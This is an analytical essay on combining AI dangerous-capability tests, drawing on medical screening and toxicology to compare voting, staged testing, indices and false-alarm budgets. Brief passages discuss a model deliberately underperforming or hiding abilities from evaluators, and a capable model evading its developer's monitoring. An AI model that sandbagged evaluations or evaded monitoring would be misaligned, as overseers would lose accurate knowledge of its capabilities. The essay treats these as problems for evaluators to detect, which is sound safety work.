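Suppose three tests measure the same capability. Each flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If one positive result is enough to flag a model, the combined tests miss only 0.8% of dangerous models (0.2³) but wrongly flag 27.1% of harmless ones (1 − 0.9³). If all three results must be positive, they wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless models (0.1³) but miss 48.8% of dangerous ones (1 − 0.8³).

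A developer can also flag a model when at least two of the three tests are positive. With a dangerous model, exactly two are positive 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) and all three 51.2% of the time, so this rule catches 89.6% of dangerous models. It is better than a single test on both measures.

| Rule | Sensitivity, independent tests | Specificity, independent tests | Sensitivity, correlated tests | Specificity, correlated tests |
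|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Any positive counts | 99.2% | 72.9% | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 97.2% | 84.8% | 93.6% |
| All must be positive | 51.2% | 99.9% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The last two columns assume that a shared cause makes all three tests give the same result half of the time (a correlation of 0.5). Every rule then performs more like a single test. When one positive result is enough to classify a model as dangerous, the share of dangerous models missed rises from 0.8% to 10.4%, so a developer that wrongly assumed the tests were independent would underestimate its miss rate by a factor of 13.

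The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad it is to miss one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the three tests are independent. Flagging a model when any test is positive, rather than when at least two are, catches about ten more dangerous models and adds 219 false alarms, or about 23 for each extra dangerous model caught. If half of the models are dangerous, that ratio falls to 2.5.

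Counting positives treats all tests as equally good, which can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an evaluator flags a model when at least two of three tests are positive. One test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 98% of harmless ones, while the other two manage only 60% on each measure. If only the good test is positive, the odds that the model is dangerous rise about 18-fold, but the rule clears it. If only the two poor tests are positive, the odds fall by more than half, but the rule flags it. An evaluator who knew the error rates could multiply the likelihood ratios instead. Nobody knows these rates well for AI tests, so a developer might simply rely on its best test alone.

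### Matching the rule to the danger

The rule should also fit how the tests relate to the harm. Voting works well when three tests measure the same ability, because it removes some of the random error. If the tests cover three different routes to a weapon, a model needs to be good at only one of them, so one positive result should be enough. If they cover three steps that an attacker must complete, it makes sense to require all three to be positive. This case is probably rare, since an attacker may be able to do the missing step alone or with other software.

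Voting across separate dangers is a serious mistake. Suppose a developer has one test each for biology, cyberattack and AI research, with the same 80% and 90% as before, and requires two positives. A model that is dangerous only in biology will be caught only if a test in another area gives a false alarm, so the rule flags it just 15% of the time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate thresholds and safeguards for these three areas, so a false alarm in cybersecurity needn't lead to blocks on biology. But some dangers get worse in combination. OpenAI notes that a model that has strong cyber skills and can work alone for long periods might get around the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. If a model reaches a threshold in any of the three areas, OpenAI may therefore require a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

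### A cheap test first, then a better one

A developer can also run the tests one after another. Suppose a cheap first test catches 95% of dangerous models and clears 80% of harmless ones. Only models that test positive go on to a confirmatory test, which catches 90% and clears 98%. If the errors are independent, the sequence catches 85.5% of dangerous models (0.95 × 0.90). It wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones (0.20 × 0.02), so its specificity is 99.6%.

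Running the tests in sequence is as accurate as running both on every model and requiring two positives, but it costs less because most models never need the second test. If 10% of models are dangerous, the first test flags 27.5% of all models. With 20 models and a confirmatory trial that costs $1.9 million, like the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, the developer would pay for five or six trials, about $10 million instead of $38 million.

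The confirmatory test causes most of the misses in this example. Out of 100 dangerous models, the first test misses five and the confirmatory test wrongly clears nine or ten more. If both tests tend to wrongly flag the same harmless models, the false alarm rate could be as high as 2%, no better than with the confirmatory test alone. The confirmatory test should therefore work differently from the first.

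### Operations for ovarian cancer

Two large trials of ovarian cancer screening used different rules for combining tests. In the American PLCO trial, women had a yearly ultrasound scan and a yearly blood test for CA-125, a protein that many ovarian tumours release. An abnormal result on either test counted as positive, and each woman's own doctor decided what to do next. *Results from four rounds of ovarian cancer screening in a randomized trial*, by Partridge, Kreimer and colleagues, reports 19.5 operations for every cancer that screening found. Of those cancers, 72% had already reached a late stage.

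The British trial, UKCTOCS, randomly assigned 202,638 women to one of two kinds of yearly screening or to none (Jacobs, Menon and colleagues, 2016, *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*). One screened group had the blood test first, and software looked for a rise above each woman's usual level. Women with a marked rise had another blood test and a scan about six weeks later. The other screened group had a scan first and, if it was abnormal, a second scan by a senior specialist.

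| Screening method | Operations per cancer found | Share of cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| PLCO: blood test and scan, either positive | 19.5 | 67% |
| UKCTOCS: scan, then another scan | About 11 | 73% |
| UKCTOCS: blood test, then scan | About 3.3 | 84% |

The blood test followed by a scan did best on both measures. The scan group also had a two-stage process, but its second stage repeated the same kind of test, which may be why it led to so many more operations. The order of the tests can't explain all the difference from PLCO. The American trial used one fixed cut-off for everybody and left follow-up to individual doctors, while the British trial managed the whole process centrally. The two trials also counted missed cancers somewhat differently.

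Neither trial showed that screening saved lives. In PLCO, 118 women in the screened group died of ovarian cancer, compared with 100 in a control group of the same size, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buys, Partridge and colleagues also report in *Effect of screening on ovarian cancer mortality* that 1,080 women had surgery after a false alarm, and 163 of them had a serious complication.

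The British results looked more hopeful at first. In 2016, Jacobs and colleagues estimated that the blood test group had 15% fewer deaths than the unscreened group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) added about five years of data, and the difference mostly disappeared. There were 296 deaths in the blood test group and 291 in the scan group, compared with 619 in an unscreened group twice the size. The blood test had found 47% more cancers at the earliest stage, but late-stage cancers fell by only about 10%.

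The better combination spared many women an unnecessary operation, but it didn't make screening worthwhile, because finding the cancers somewhat earlier did not prevent deaths. Similarly, even a very accurate alarm is of little use to an AI developer that has already published the model's weights.

### Many diseases from one blood spot

Newborn screening laboratories test a few drops of dried blood for many rare diseases. *Second-tier strategies in newborn screening* (Gramer and Hoffmann, 2022) notes that each added disease usually brings more false alarms. Laboratories limit these by running a second, slower and more specific test on the same blood spot before anyone contacts the family.

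*Expanded Screening of One Million Swedish Babies with R4S and CLIR* (Sörensen, von Döbeln and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of screening for 20 diseases with one main method. The laboratory recalled 665 babies, of whom 311 had one of the diseases, and knows of only four cases it missed. The 354 false alarms amount to 0.035% of the babies screened. In PLCO, by comparison, an estimated 26% of women had a false alarm after just four tests. A large battery can evidently raise few false alarms if each test is specific enough.

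Second-stage tests were an important part of this. Among roughly the first 7,300 Swedish babies, the screen for isovaleric aciduria raised 11 false alarms, caused by an antibiotic some mothers had taken, and found no true cases. The laboratory added a second test that distinguishes traces of the drug from the disease, and has had only one false alarm for the disease since. For another group of diseases, a second test raised the positive predictive value from 34% to 62%.

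Newborn screening for congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder that can kill a baby within weeks, is especially prone to false alarms. *Wisconsin's Screening Algorithm for the Identification of Newborns with Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* (Bialk, Lasarev and Held, 2019) reports results for 63,725 babies. The first test flagged 472 and the second flagged 29. Eight of those 29 had clear enough results to go straight to a specialist, who confirmed the disease in five.

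A second test can also allow a lower alarm threshold on the first. *Can Incorporating Molecular Testing Improve the Accuracy of Newborn Screening* (Sarafoglou, Gaviglio and colleagues, 2024) used stored blood spots from a year of births in Minnesota to compare the state's two-stage screen with a design that used a lower first threshold, followed by genetic tests.

| 68,659 births | Two-stage screen in use | Lower first line, then genetic tests |
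|---|---|---|
| Babies needing a second test | 621 | 4,018 |
| False alarms | 91 | 52 |
| Cases found | 1 | 3 |
| Cases missed | 2 | 0 |

The new design would have been better at finding cases and avoiding false alarms, but it needed more than six times as many second tests. Three cases are also very few. Sarafoglou and colleagues had set the lower cutoff using the hormone levels of babies the state was known to have missed, so the new design was partly guaranteed to find those babies.

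When two tests are run in sequence, either one can miss cases. *Neonatal Screening for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia in Turkey* describes 11 years of earlier results from Minnesota, where the first test missed seven affected babies and the second wrongly cleared four more.

*The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* (Gavrilov, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) describes a tragic case from another disease. A baby's first result was high, but a repeat sample at 13 days fell below the cut-off, and the laboratory cleared the baby. Normal levels drop quickly after birth, so the second result was more abnormal for the baby's age than the first. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by retesting a model with a smaller token budget and keeping the same alarm threshold.

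### Staged tests for AI models

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a staged plan for companies whose models are well behind the best, begins with cheap benchmarks of general ability, biology, cyberattack and programming. The company sets a threshold for each benchmark, and on the dangerous subjects the threshold is well below the scores of human experts. If a model crosses even one threshold, the company runs more intensive evaluations. These might include a trial of how much the model helps non-experts with safe tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon.

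Treating any single positive test as a positive overall makes sense at this first stage, where a false alarm only leads to more testing. METR's second stage is stricter than a medical confirmatory test, because an unclear result doesn't cancel the first positive. The company has to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and if it can't, it must add safeguards or stop development until it has them.

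OpenAI runs automated tests often enough to keep up with frequent releases, and checks them with periodic "deeper dives". Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for European law, says OpenAI will keep using the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons also worked like a sequence. Both automated tests were positive, but Anthropic then overruled them based on red teaming by specialists.

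Staging saves little on the strongest models, because they all saturate the cheap tests and go on to the second stage. A sequence is also risky where most models are dangerous. If 80% of models had the capability, 37% of the models cleared by the sequence above would have it. Where a capability is this common, a developer should keep its safeguards on even when the sequence clears a model.

The developer also has to decide what to do while it waits for the second result, which may take months if it comes from a human trial. The Swedish laboratory closes at weekends, so on Fridays it may recall a baby for certain fast-moving diseases before the second test is finished. A developer could apply temporary safeguards, with a date for removing them if the trial finds no danger.

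Some first results are extreme enough to act on at once. In Germany's screen for cystic fibrosis, a baby in the top 0.1% on the first test counts as positive without further laboratory tests. This protects babies with rare mutations that the genetic test would miss. However, Gramer and Hoffmann report that only one in five positives from the German screen is correct, and they attribute the low figure to this rule.

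The British ovarian cancer trial set its first-stage cut-offs partly by workload, adjusting them so that about 2% of women a year went on to a prompt scan. This is reasonable for a disease whose prevalence is stable. But an AI developer that always sent the same share of its models for confirmatory testing would miss a growing number of dangerous models as capabilities increased.

### One score for everything

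An evaluator can also merge many test scores into a single index with one alarm threshold. Similarly, medical researchers are developing blood tests that look for many cancers at once. Constantin, Sina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Opportunities for Early Cancer Detection* that such a test has one fixed false alarm rate, while false alarms add up across separate tests. A positive result is also more likely to be correct, because more people have some kind of cancer than have any particular one. But doctors also need to know where the tumour is, so a yes-or-no result isn't enough.

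An AI capability index has the same advantage, since adding a test to the index doesn't add another alarm. But an average can hide a high score on one test. A model that scores 60 in each of biology, cyberattack and AI research has the same average as one that scores 90, 45 and 45. If the alarm line is 70, neither model triggers the alarm, even if a score of 90 in biology is dangerous. With ten tests in the index, a jump of 20 points on one of them raises the average by only two.

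Such uneven profiles are probably unusual among general-purpose models, because those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They are more likely in models built for one field, such as OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind-6. METR's template therefore sends any model with special training on chemical or biological data straight to the intensive evaluations. It also sets a separate threshold for each benchmark instead of averaging the scores.

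Even a single category can hide differences in capability. OpenAI groups biological and chemical weapons together and uses its biology tests as the indicators for both, because a biological attack could do more harm. A model that was unusually good at chemistry could therefore stay below the threshold.

An index is most useful for deciding which models need closer testing. A developer has to look at the scores on each test to choose safeguards. The developer should also recalculate old models' index scores whenever it replaces a test in the index.

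### If the first test misses

The main objection to a sequence is that a dangerous model missed by the first test never reaches the second. The model might have refused the questions, run out of tokens, lacked the right tools or deliberately done badly. Suppose this lowers the sensitivity of the first test from 95% to 50%. The sequence then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and even a perfect confirmatory test would raise that only to 50%. Running both tests on every model and counting any positive would still catch 95%, but it would wrongly flag about 22% of harmless models and require the expensive test every time.

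Evaluators can make the first stage very sensitive by lowering its threshold, as Sarafoglou and colleagues did. They can also make the first test an easier version of the second, so that any model able to do the hard task should manage the easy one. Neither approach helps much against a model that hides its abilities. For that case, OpenAI's framework suggests finding a test method that overcomes the problem, or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities based on results where it wasn't holding back.

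Developers can also run the confirmatory test on a random sample of models that passed the initial test. The British trial could count the cancers it missed because national registries recorded cancers in women whose screening had been clear. AI developers have no such registry, so they have to test for missed dangers themselves. OpenAI's deeper dives could do this if some of them cover models with reassuring automated results.

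Randomly checking whole models would require too many models, though. If 10% of models are dangerous and the first test catches only half of those, about 6.5% of the cleared models are dangerous. An evaluator would have to run the confirmatory test on 50 cleared models for a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one. At $1.9 million a trial, that would cost $95 million, and there may not be 50 suitable models.

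It is more practical for specialists to recheck a random sample of 50 tasks that one model failed, using better tools, more attempts and further training to try to get it to succeed. If the model can do 10% of the tasks it failed, they have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), provided their methods work. If the model hides its abilities from the specialists too, the check will find nothing, and the developer will have to look for signs of those abilities in the model's ordinary work.

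## How many tests a battery should hold

Once a developer has a rule for combining test results, they can work out what one more test would change. The test is worth adding if the harm it prevents outweighs the losses from its false alarms and the resources needed to run it.

### A rule for adding a test

For each model tested, a new test pays for itself when:

prevalence × extra sensitivity × harm avoided > (1 − prevalence) × extra false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + running cost

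A test's extra sensitivity is the amount it adds to the sensitivity of the whole battery. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models on its own has an extra sensitivity of zero if the other tests already catch those models.

Suppose prevalence is 10% and a new test raises the battery's sensitivity by two percentage points and its false alarm rate by five. Among 1,000 models, the battery then catches two more dangerous ones and wrongly flags 45 more harmless ones. Ignoring running costs, the test is worth adding only if the harm avoided per additional catch is more than 22.5 times the cost of a false alarm. This threshold rises to 122.5 at a prevalence of 2% and falls to 2.5 at 50%. Running costs often matter much less. At 10% prevalence, if a false alarm costs $10 million, running the test at $100,000 per model raises the harm each catch must avoid from $225 million to $275 million.

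A catastrophe can easily meet this condition. If a missed model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $10 trillion disaster, and safeguards would halve that chance, catching the model avoids an expected $5 billion of harm, or 500 times the $10 million cost of a false alarm. At 10% prevalence, the test would be worth adding even if each false alarm cost $200 million. This is the strongest case for more tests, but it depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody has measured. If that chance is one in 100,000, catching the model avoids only an expected $50 million of harm, and the same test isn't worth its false alarms.

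### Why each further test adds less

As a battery grows, fewer dangerous models remain for a new test to catch. The table shows this for hypothetical tests of one danger, each of which catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It assumes that the tests' errors are independent, that one positive result is enough to flag a model, and that 10% of models are dangerous.

| Test added | Extra sensitivity (points) | Extra false alarm rate (points) | Harm avoided must exceed the cost of a false alarm by a factor of |
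|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 2nd | 25 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 5th | 3.1 | 4.1 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.1 | 3.2 | 290 |
| 15th | 0.003 | 2.4 | 7,200 |

If catching a dangerous model avoids 100 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, the developer should stop at eight tests. At 1,000 times it should stop at 11, and at 10,000 times at 15. A tenfold increase in this ratio justifies only three or four more tests. The developer should use fewer tests if they tend to miss the same models, and could use more if it combined the results in a way that produced fewer false alarms, such as requiring a confirmatory test.

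The mathematical model by Bova and colleagues has the same diminishing returns, although it leaves out false alarms. It places dangers on a scale from 0 to 10, with a capability threshold at 5. The chance of missing an AI model that crosses the threshold falls exponentially with the amount of testing above it, so doubling the testing squares that chance. A first doubling might cut it from 10% to 1%, and a second to 0.01%. Gaps in the testing are much more damaging. In one of their illustrations, the chance of a miss is just under 10% when testing is even across the scale, and 40% when testing drops off above level 6.

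*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on AI agents. It used newly generated test cases to look for unsafe behaviours that rules drawn from existing benchmarks didn't cover. The share found rose as the number of cases went from 10 to 100, then levelled off. The final share varied with the agent's environment.

The table applies to each danger separately. A tenth test of biological knowledge adds almost nothing, while the first test of another danger could add 50 points. The total number of tests in a battery is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs another.

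### When the size of the harm stops mattering

The argument from unequal harms depends on people responding to true alarms as reliably after the new test is added as before. A true alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If a new test raises sensitivity from 95% to 97%, but people act on 2.1% fewer true alarms, that cancels the gain (0.97 × 0.979 ≈ 0.95). This is true however large the harm is, because its size multiplies the benefit with and without the new test equally.

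For the tests in the table, suppose each one after the first makes people 1% less likely to act on a true alarm. The battery then prevents the most harm with six tests, even if a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm. If the drop is only 0.1% per test, the best number is nine. Both percentages are guesses. Nurses responded more slowly after many alarms that needed no action, but nobody has measured this in people who read AI test results. A weaker response to alarms matters less for a battery that misses a lot. For example, raising sensitivity from 60% to 70% is a gain unless people become at least 14% less likely to act on a true alarm.

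*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves that when a company monitors an AI agent already in use, an evaluation is worth nothing if the company can't repair the agent or has fixed its repairs in advance. The company then loses what it paid for the evaluation. A finding is also worthless if the best repair would be the same whatever the evaluation found. Anthropic would almost certainly have kept its biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 whatever the scores, so one more test of whether the model had reached CB-1 would have been worth little for that decision.

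More tests can even make the response worse. Bova and colleagues describe how staff facing a deadline might dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, perhaps by adding new tests that would distort the overall estimate of danger.

A developer can avoid much of this by fixing its response in advance, such as applying temporary safeguards after any positive result. People's willingness to act then matters less, and the argument from unequal harms regains most of its strength. But every false alarm then triggers that response, even one that a sensible reader would have dismissed.

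### Dividing a fixed budget

Adding tests also leaves fewer attempts for each one. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. This rule comes from medical statistics, and Kaur derives the evidential ceiling from the same result. After 4,000 failed attempts at one dangerous task, the limit is about 0.075%. If the evaluator divides the 4,000 attempts equally among ten tests, the limit for each is about 0.75%. To be 95% confident of all ten limits at once, the evaluator has to raise them to about 1.3%.

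Dividing 4,000 attempts among ten tests makes sense if the tests cover different dangers and a success rate of 0.75% would be low enough. A single 4,000-attempt test would leave the other nine dangers untested. But an attacker who can try thousands of times may need only a very low success rate. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would have no successes in a 400-attempt test 67% of the time, compared with 2% for a 4,000-attempt test.

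An evaluator can give some tests more attempts than others. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, compared ways of choosing which task to run next, using 824 recorded attempts by an AI agent at 70 airline customer service tasks. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. Their adaptive method favoured tasks where failure seemed likely and would be serious, and updated its estimates after each attempt.

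| Attempts allowed | Equal division | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 86% |
| 300 | 37% | 90% |
| 700 | 81% | 99.7% |

The percentages compare the weighted failures found with the maximum possible in the same number of attempts. With 50 attempts, equal division used about a third of them on tasks the agent never failed, while the adaptive method used less than 3%. A simpler rule, which ranked tasks by consequences and observed failure rate, reached 82%, so a developer could get most of the benefit without sophisticated statistics.

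This method is good at finding failures, but it distorts estimates of how common they are because it keeps returning to the worst tasks. Evaluators could use it to learn whether a model can do something dangerous at all, but they should spread the attempts more evenly if they need an average score to compare with an alarm line.

Repeating old tests also uses the budget. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for how often to test a system that drifts over time. If sampling error is small compared with the drift, the best interval is √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of one round of testing, κ measures the loss from being uncertain about the system, and q is the rate at which that uncertainty grows. When extra tests make each round four times as expensive, the best interval doubles, so people will often rely on older results. In Zhang and Esposito's data from an AI agent that interviews job applicants,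 the uncertainty took about five weeks to grow as large as the biggest change between software versions. That figure is imprecise because it depends on a few abrupt changes.

### How toxicologists went from three tests to two

Toxicologists have already argued over how many tests a battery should hold, and they had better data than AI evaluators do. To find out whether a chemical might cause cancer by damaging DNA, toxicologists first test it on bacteria and on cells in a dish. An older guideline for drug makers from the FDA, the US drug regulator, supports using several tests because no single one can detect every relevant substance.

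Adding tests didn't always help. Purchase, Longstaff and colleagues (1978), in *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens*, tried six tests on 58 carcinogens and 62 harmless chemicals. The best two were right 94% and 93% of the time, and using both was better than using either alone. Adding the other four caught more carcinogens but greatly increased the number of errors. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) compared four tests on 73 chemicals. Each agreed with the results in rodents only about 60% of the time, and the study found no evidence that they made up for each other's mistakes.

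In 2005, Kirkland and colleagues checked a standard battery of three tests: one for mutations in bacteria, one for mutations in mammalian cells, and one for damage to chromosomes. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* (Atienzar, Blomme and colleagues, 2016) reports that the battery caught 93% of rodent carcinogens but also flagged about 80% of 177 non-carcinogens. If 10% of chemicals cause cancer, a positive result raises the chance that a particular chemical does from 10% to only 11%. A negative result lowers it to 4%, so the battery was still somewhat useful for ruling chemicals out.

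*Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites* (Fowler, Bearzatto and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators eventually dropped the mutation test on mammalian cells for many products. One common version of that test had a specificity of only 39% to 44%, so on its own it flagged more than half of harmless chemicals. A later analysis with more data found that the bacterial test and a chromosome test called the micronucleus test were enough to detect the relevant carcinogens. Regulators of drugs, cosmetics and European food accepted two tests. Fowler and colleagues also cite a 2017 strategy paper, which noted that people generally felt three tests were safer, although three were no more accurate than two.

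European rules still require three tests for the substances that pesticides leave in groundwater. Defenders of the third test worried that the databases held too few results from modern animal tests, and few of the chemicals in them were related to pesticides. Fowler and colleagues therefore collected 104 study reports on 18 pesticide-related materials from eight companies. The mammalian cell test had flagged 15 materials that the bacterial test cleared. Follow-up tests in animals were negative for all 18, so the third test seemed to have led only to unnecessary animal testing.

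This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the researchers worked for pesticide companies, and the companies chose which materials to submit after being asked for cases where the third test was positive or unclear. Even if the 15 materials were a random sample, finding no true positives among them would be consistent with a true rate of up to 18%.

A negative result in animals doesn't always prove that a positive result in cells was a false alarm. One of the older follow-up tests, which measures DNA repair, detected only 7 of 41 carcinogens that another animal test had failed to identify clearly, according to *Clarification of some aspects related to genotoxicity assessment*, an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority. Fowler and colleagues say that companies never relied on this test alone. In *Correlation between the results of in vitro and in vivo chromosomal damage*, Yamamura,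 Aruga and colleagues (2018) looked at 18 possible drugs that had tested positive for chromosome damage in cells. Only three (17%) were positive in animals, but ten of the others never reached the blood levels that had caused damage in the dish. Among the eight drugs with high enough exposure, the three positives make up 38%. A follow-up test that gave an AI model too few tokens could miss a real capability in the same way.

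One of Fowler's cases also shows that a strict rule can prolong a false alarm. A laboratory judged a material negative because an effect had appeared only once, at a highly toxic dose, and two repeats hadn't reproduced it. The material still had to go through animal tests. Fowler and colleagues complain that regulators often accept only "clearly negative" results.

AI evaluators have no comparable collection of known cases, but they could at least follow the toxicologists and ask how many dangerous models a test has caught that the rest of the battery missed.

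### Conditions for admitting a test

Doctors have formal criteria for starting a screening programme, and accuracy is only one of them. Wilson and Jungner wrote the best-known list for the World Health Organization in 1968. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments, uses a longer list that also asks for trials showing that a programme reduces deaths or illness. Several of these criteria have a natural equivalent for AI:

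| In medicine | For a dangerous capability test |
|---|---|
| Doctors have an accepted treatment | The developer has a safeguard that would reduce the danger |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist | A confirmatory test and people to run it are ready |
| Researchers know the usual range of results and have agreed a cut-off | Evaluators have scores from earlier models and have set the alarm line |
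| Doctors agree on whom to treat | A written rule states what each result will lead to |
| Trials show that screening improves health | Past results have led to better decisions |

The last requirement, proof that the test prevents harm, is the hardest to meet. Ovarian cancer screening found cancers earlier and still didn't prevent deaths. No one can run a trial in which some dangerous models are released untested, so a developer that insisted on such proof would have no battery at all. Doctors can also wait for a trial to finish, while a new kind of AI danger may arrive within months. The other four requirements are within a developer's control, and it is reasonable to insist on them before a test can delay a release. If no safeguard exists, the test may still be worth running, because the developer can decide not to release the model.

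*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that evaluators start with the decision a test will inform, then describe the threat, work out which capabilities it requires, and set the threshold last. In its example, the decision is whether to allow the release of a model that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. Even an accurate test of expert hackers working with the model would be a poor fit for that decision.

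In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) argue that each evaluation of a company's AI products should have a clear role in a decision, because every new one makes the results harder to interpret as a whole. Some evaluations can block a launch, while others only help developers find and fix a weakness. The group, which includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, disagreed about how to control the growing number of evaluations. Some wanted better systems for running and inspecting many of them, and others wanted to measure how closely each one is connected to the company's goals.

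OpenAI's "informational" assessments are a step towards this separation, since they don't add to the formal false alarm rate. In practice, though, a developer would find it hard to ignore a frightening score, even from a test with no official role in decisions.

### Trimming and retiring tests

Evaluators can often reduce the computing a test needs without removing the test. Hugging Face describes how researchers cut the computing for a large set of question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models almost the same. Others reduced a general knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks shrink only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for shrinking tests in which the agent has to train a model.

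These methods are designed to preserve the ranking of models, which isn't what developers need for a safety decision. The method for agent benchmarks keeps only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, so it drops the tasks that almost no agent could do, where a new dangerous ability would show up first. A developer trimming a dangerous capability test should remove the easy tasks and keep the very hard ones.

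Dropping questions from a test saves money, but the test can still raise a false alarm. To see whether it could drop the whole test, a developer can check which past release decisions would have changed without it. A short record is weak evidence, because a test that made no difference to 20 releases might still matter for up to 14% of future ones. That may be reason enough to keep a test for a catastrophic danger.

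Saturated tests are easier to decide on, because a positive result no longer adds information. A developer can drop the test for its strongest models and keep it for smaller ones, which may still fail it. But if earlier models reached a threshold on the retired test, the developer shouldn't treat the next model as below that threshold just because it wasn't tested.

Developers could decide in advance when to retire a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. It also proposes regular in-depth reviews, with extra ones after a major release or a serious incident. A developer could apply the idea of automatic lapse to a single test by recording that the test can no longer delay a release once all models from the past two generations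 have crossed its threshold. Setting the condition in advance would make it harder to retire a test simply because its latest result was inconvenient.

The replacement should be ready before the old test saturates. Bova and colleagues found in their simulations that an evaluator who builds tests only for dangers just beyond current models will increasingly underestimate the danger as models improve. An evaluator who tests only around a distant threshold can't see how quickly models are approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two kinds of test, and warn that evaluators who start late must spend more money in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

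### A budget for false alarms

A developer can also use the Bonferroni correction to limit the overall chance of a false alarm and divide that limit among the tests. If it accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm on a harmless model, each of ten tests could have a 1% false alarm rate. Anyone proposing an eleventh would then need to say which existing test should become less sensitive or be removed to make room for it.

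The shares needn't be equal. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), which divides an error budget among the steps of an AI agent's work, points out that this kind of limit depends only on the total. A developer could give 4% to its test for the worst danger and divide the remaining 6% among nine others. The first test would then have a lower alarm line and be less likely to miss the danger, with the same overall protection against false alarms.

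Nobody knows the actual false alarm rates of AI tests, so a developer would have to begin with a rough substitute, such as the share of positives that a good confirmatory test overturns. The developer should limit only false alarms, because a limit on all positives would force it to ignore more true ones as dangerous models became common. The limit should also vary by danger. Where a miss could be catastrophic and responding to a positive takes little time or money, the rule for adding a test may justify a false alarm rate far above 10%.

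### When several authorities want tests

Governments can enlarge a battery without anyone judging it as a whole. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues in *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, so it doesn't impose a list of tests. But Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been suitably tested for safety before they allow its release. If three governments each required ten different tests, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 40% for a single set of ten.

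Governments could reduce this by accepting one run of a common test, while each still decided for itself what the result meant. Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive benchmark result twice would save more money than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. It supports Every Eval Ever, a standard format for sharing detailed results. Evaluators can't publish full records of tests on weapons or cyberattack, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could see the confidential material and publish a summary, while company boards and some regulators would get the full report. Several governments could then rely on the same audit.

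A serious drawback of sharing tests is that every institute then has the same blind spots. Three tests with independent errors would rarely all miss the same dangerous model. A developer might train its models to do well on a shared test, or to refuse its specific questions. It makes most sense for institutes to share routine tests they would otherwise repeat in nearly the same form, and to spend the savings on methods nobody else is using.
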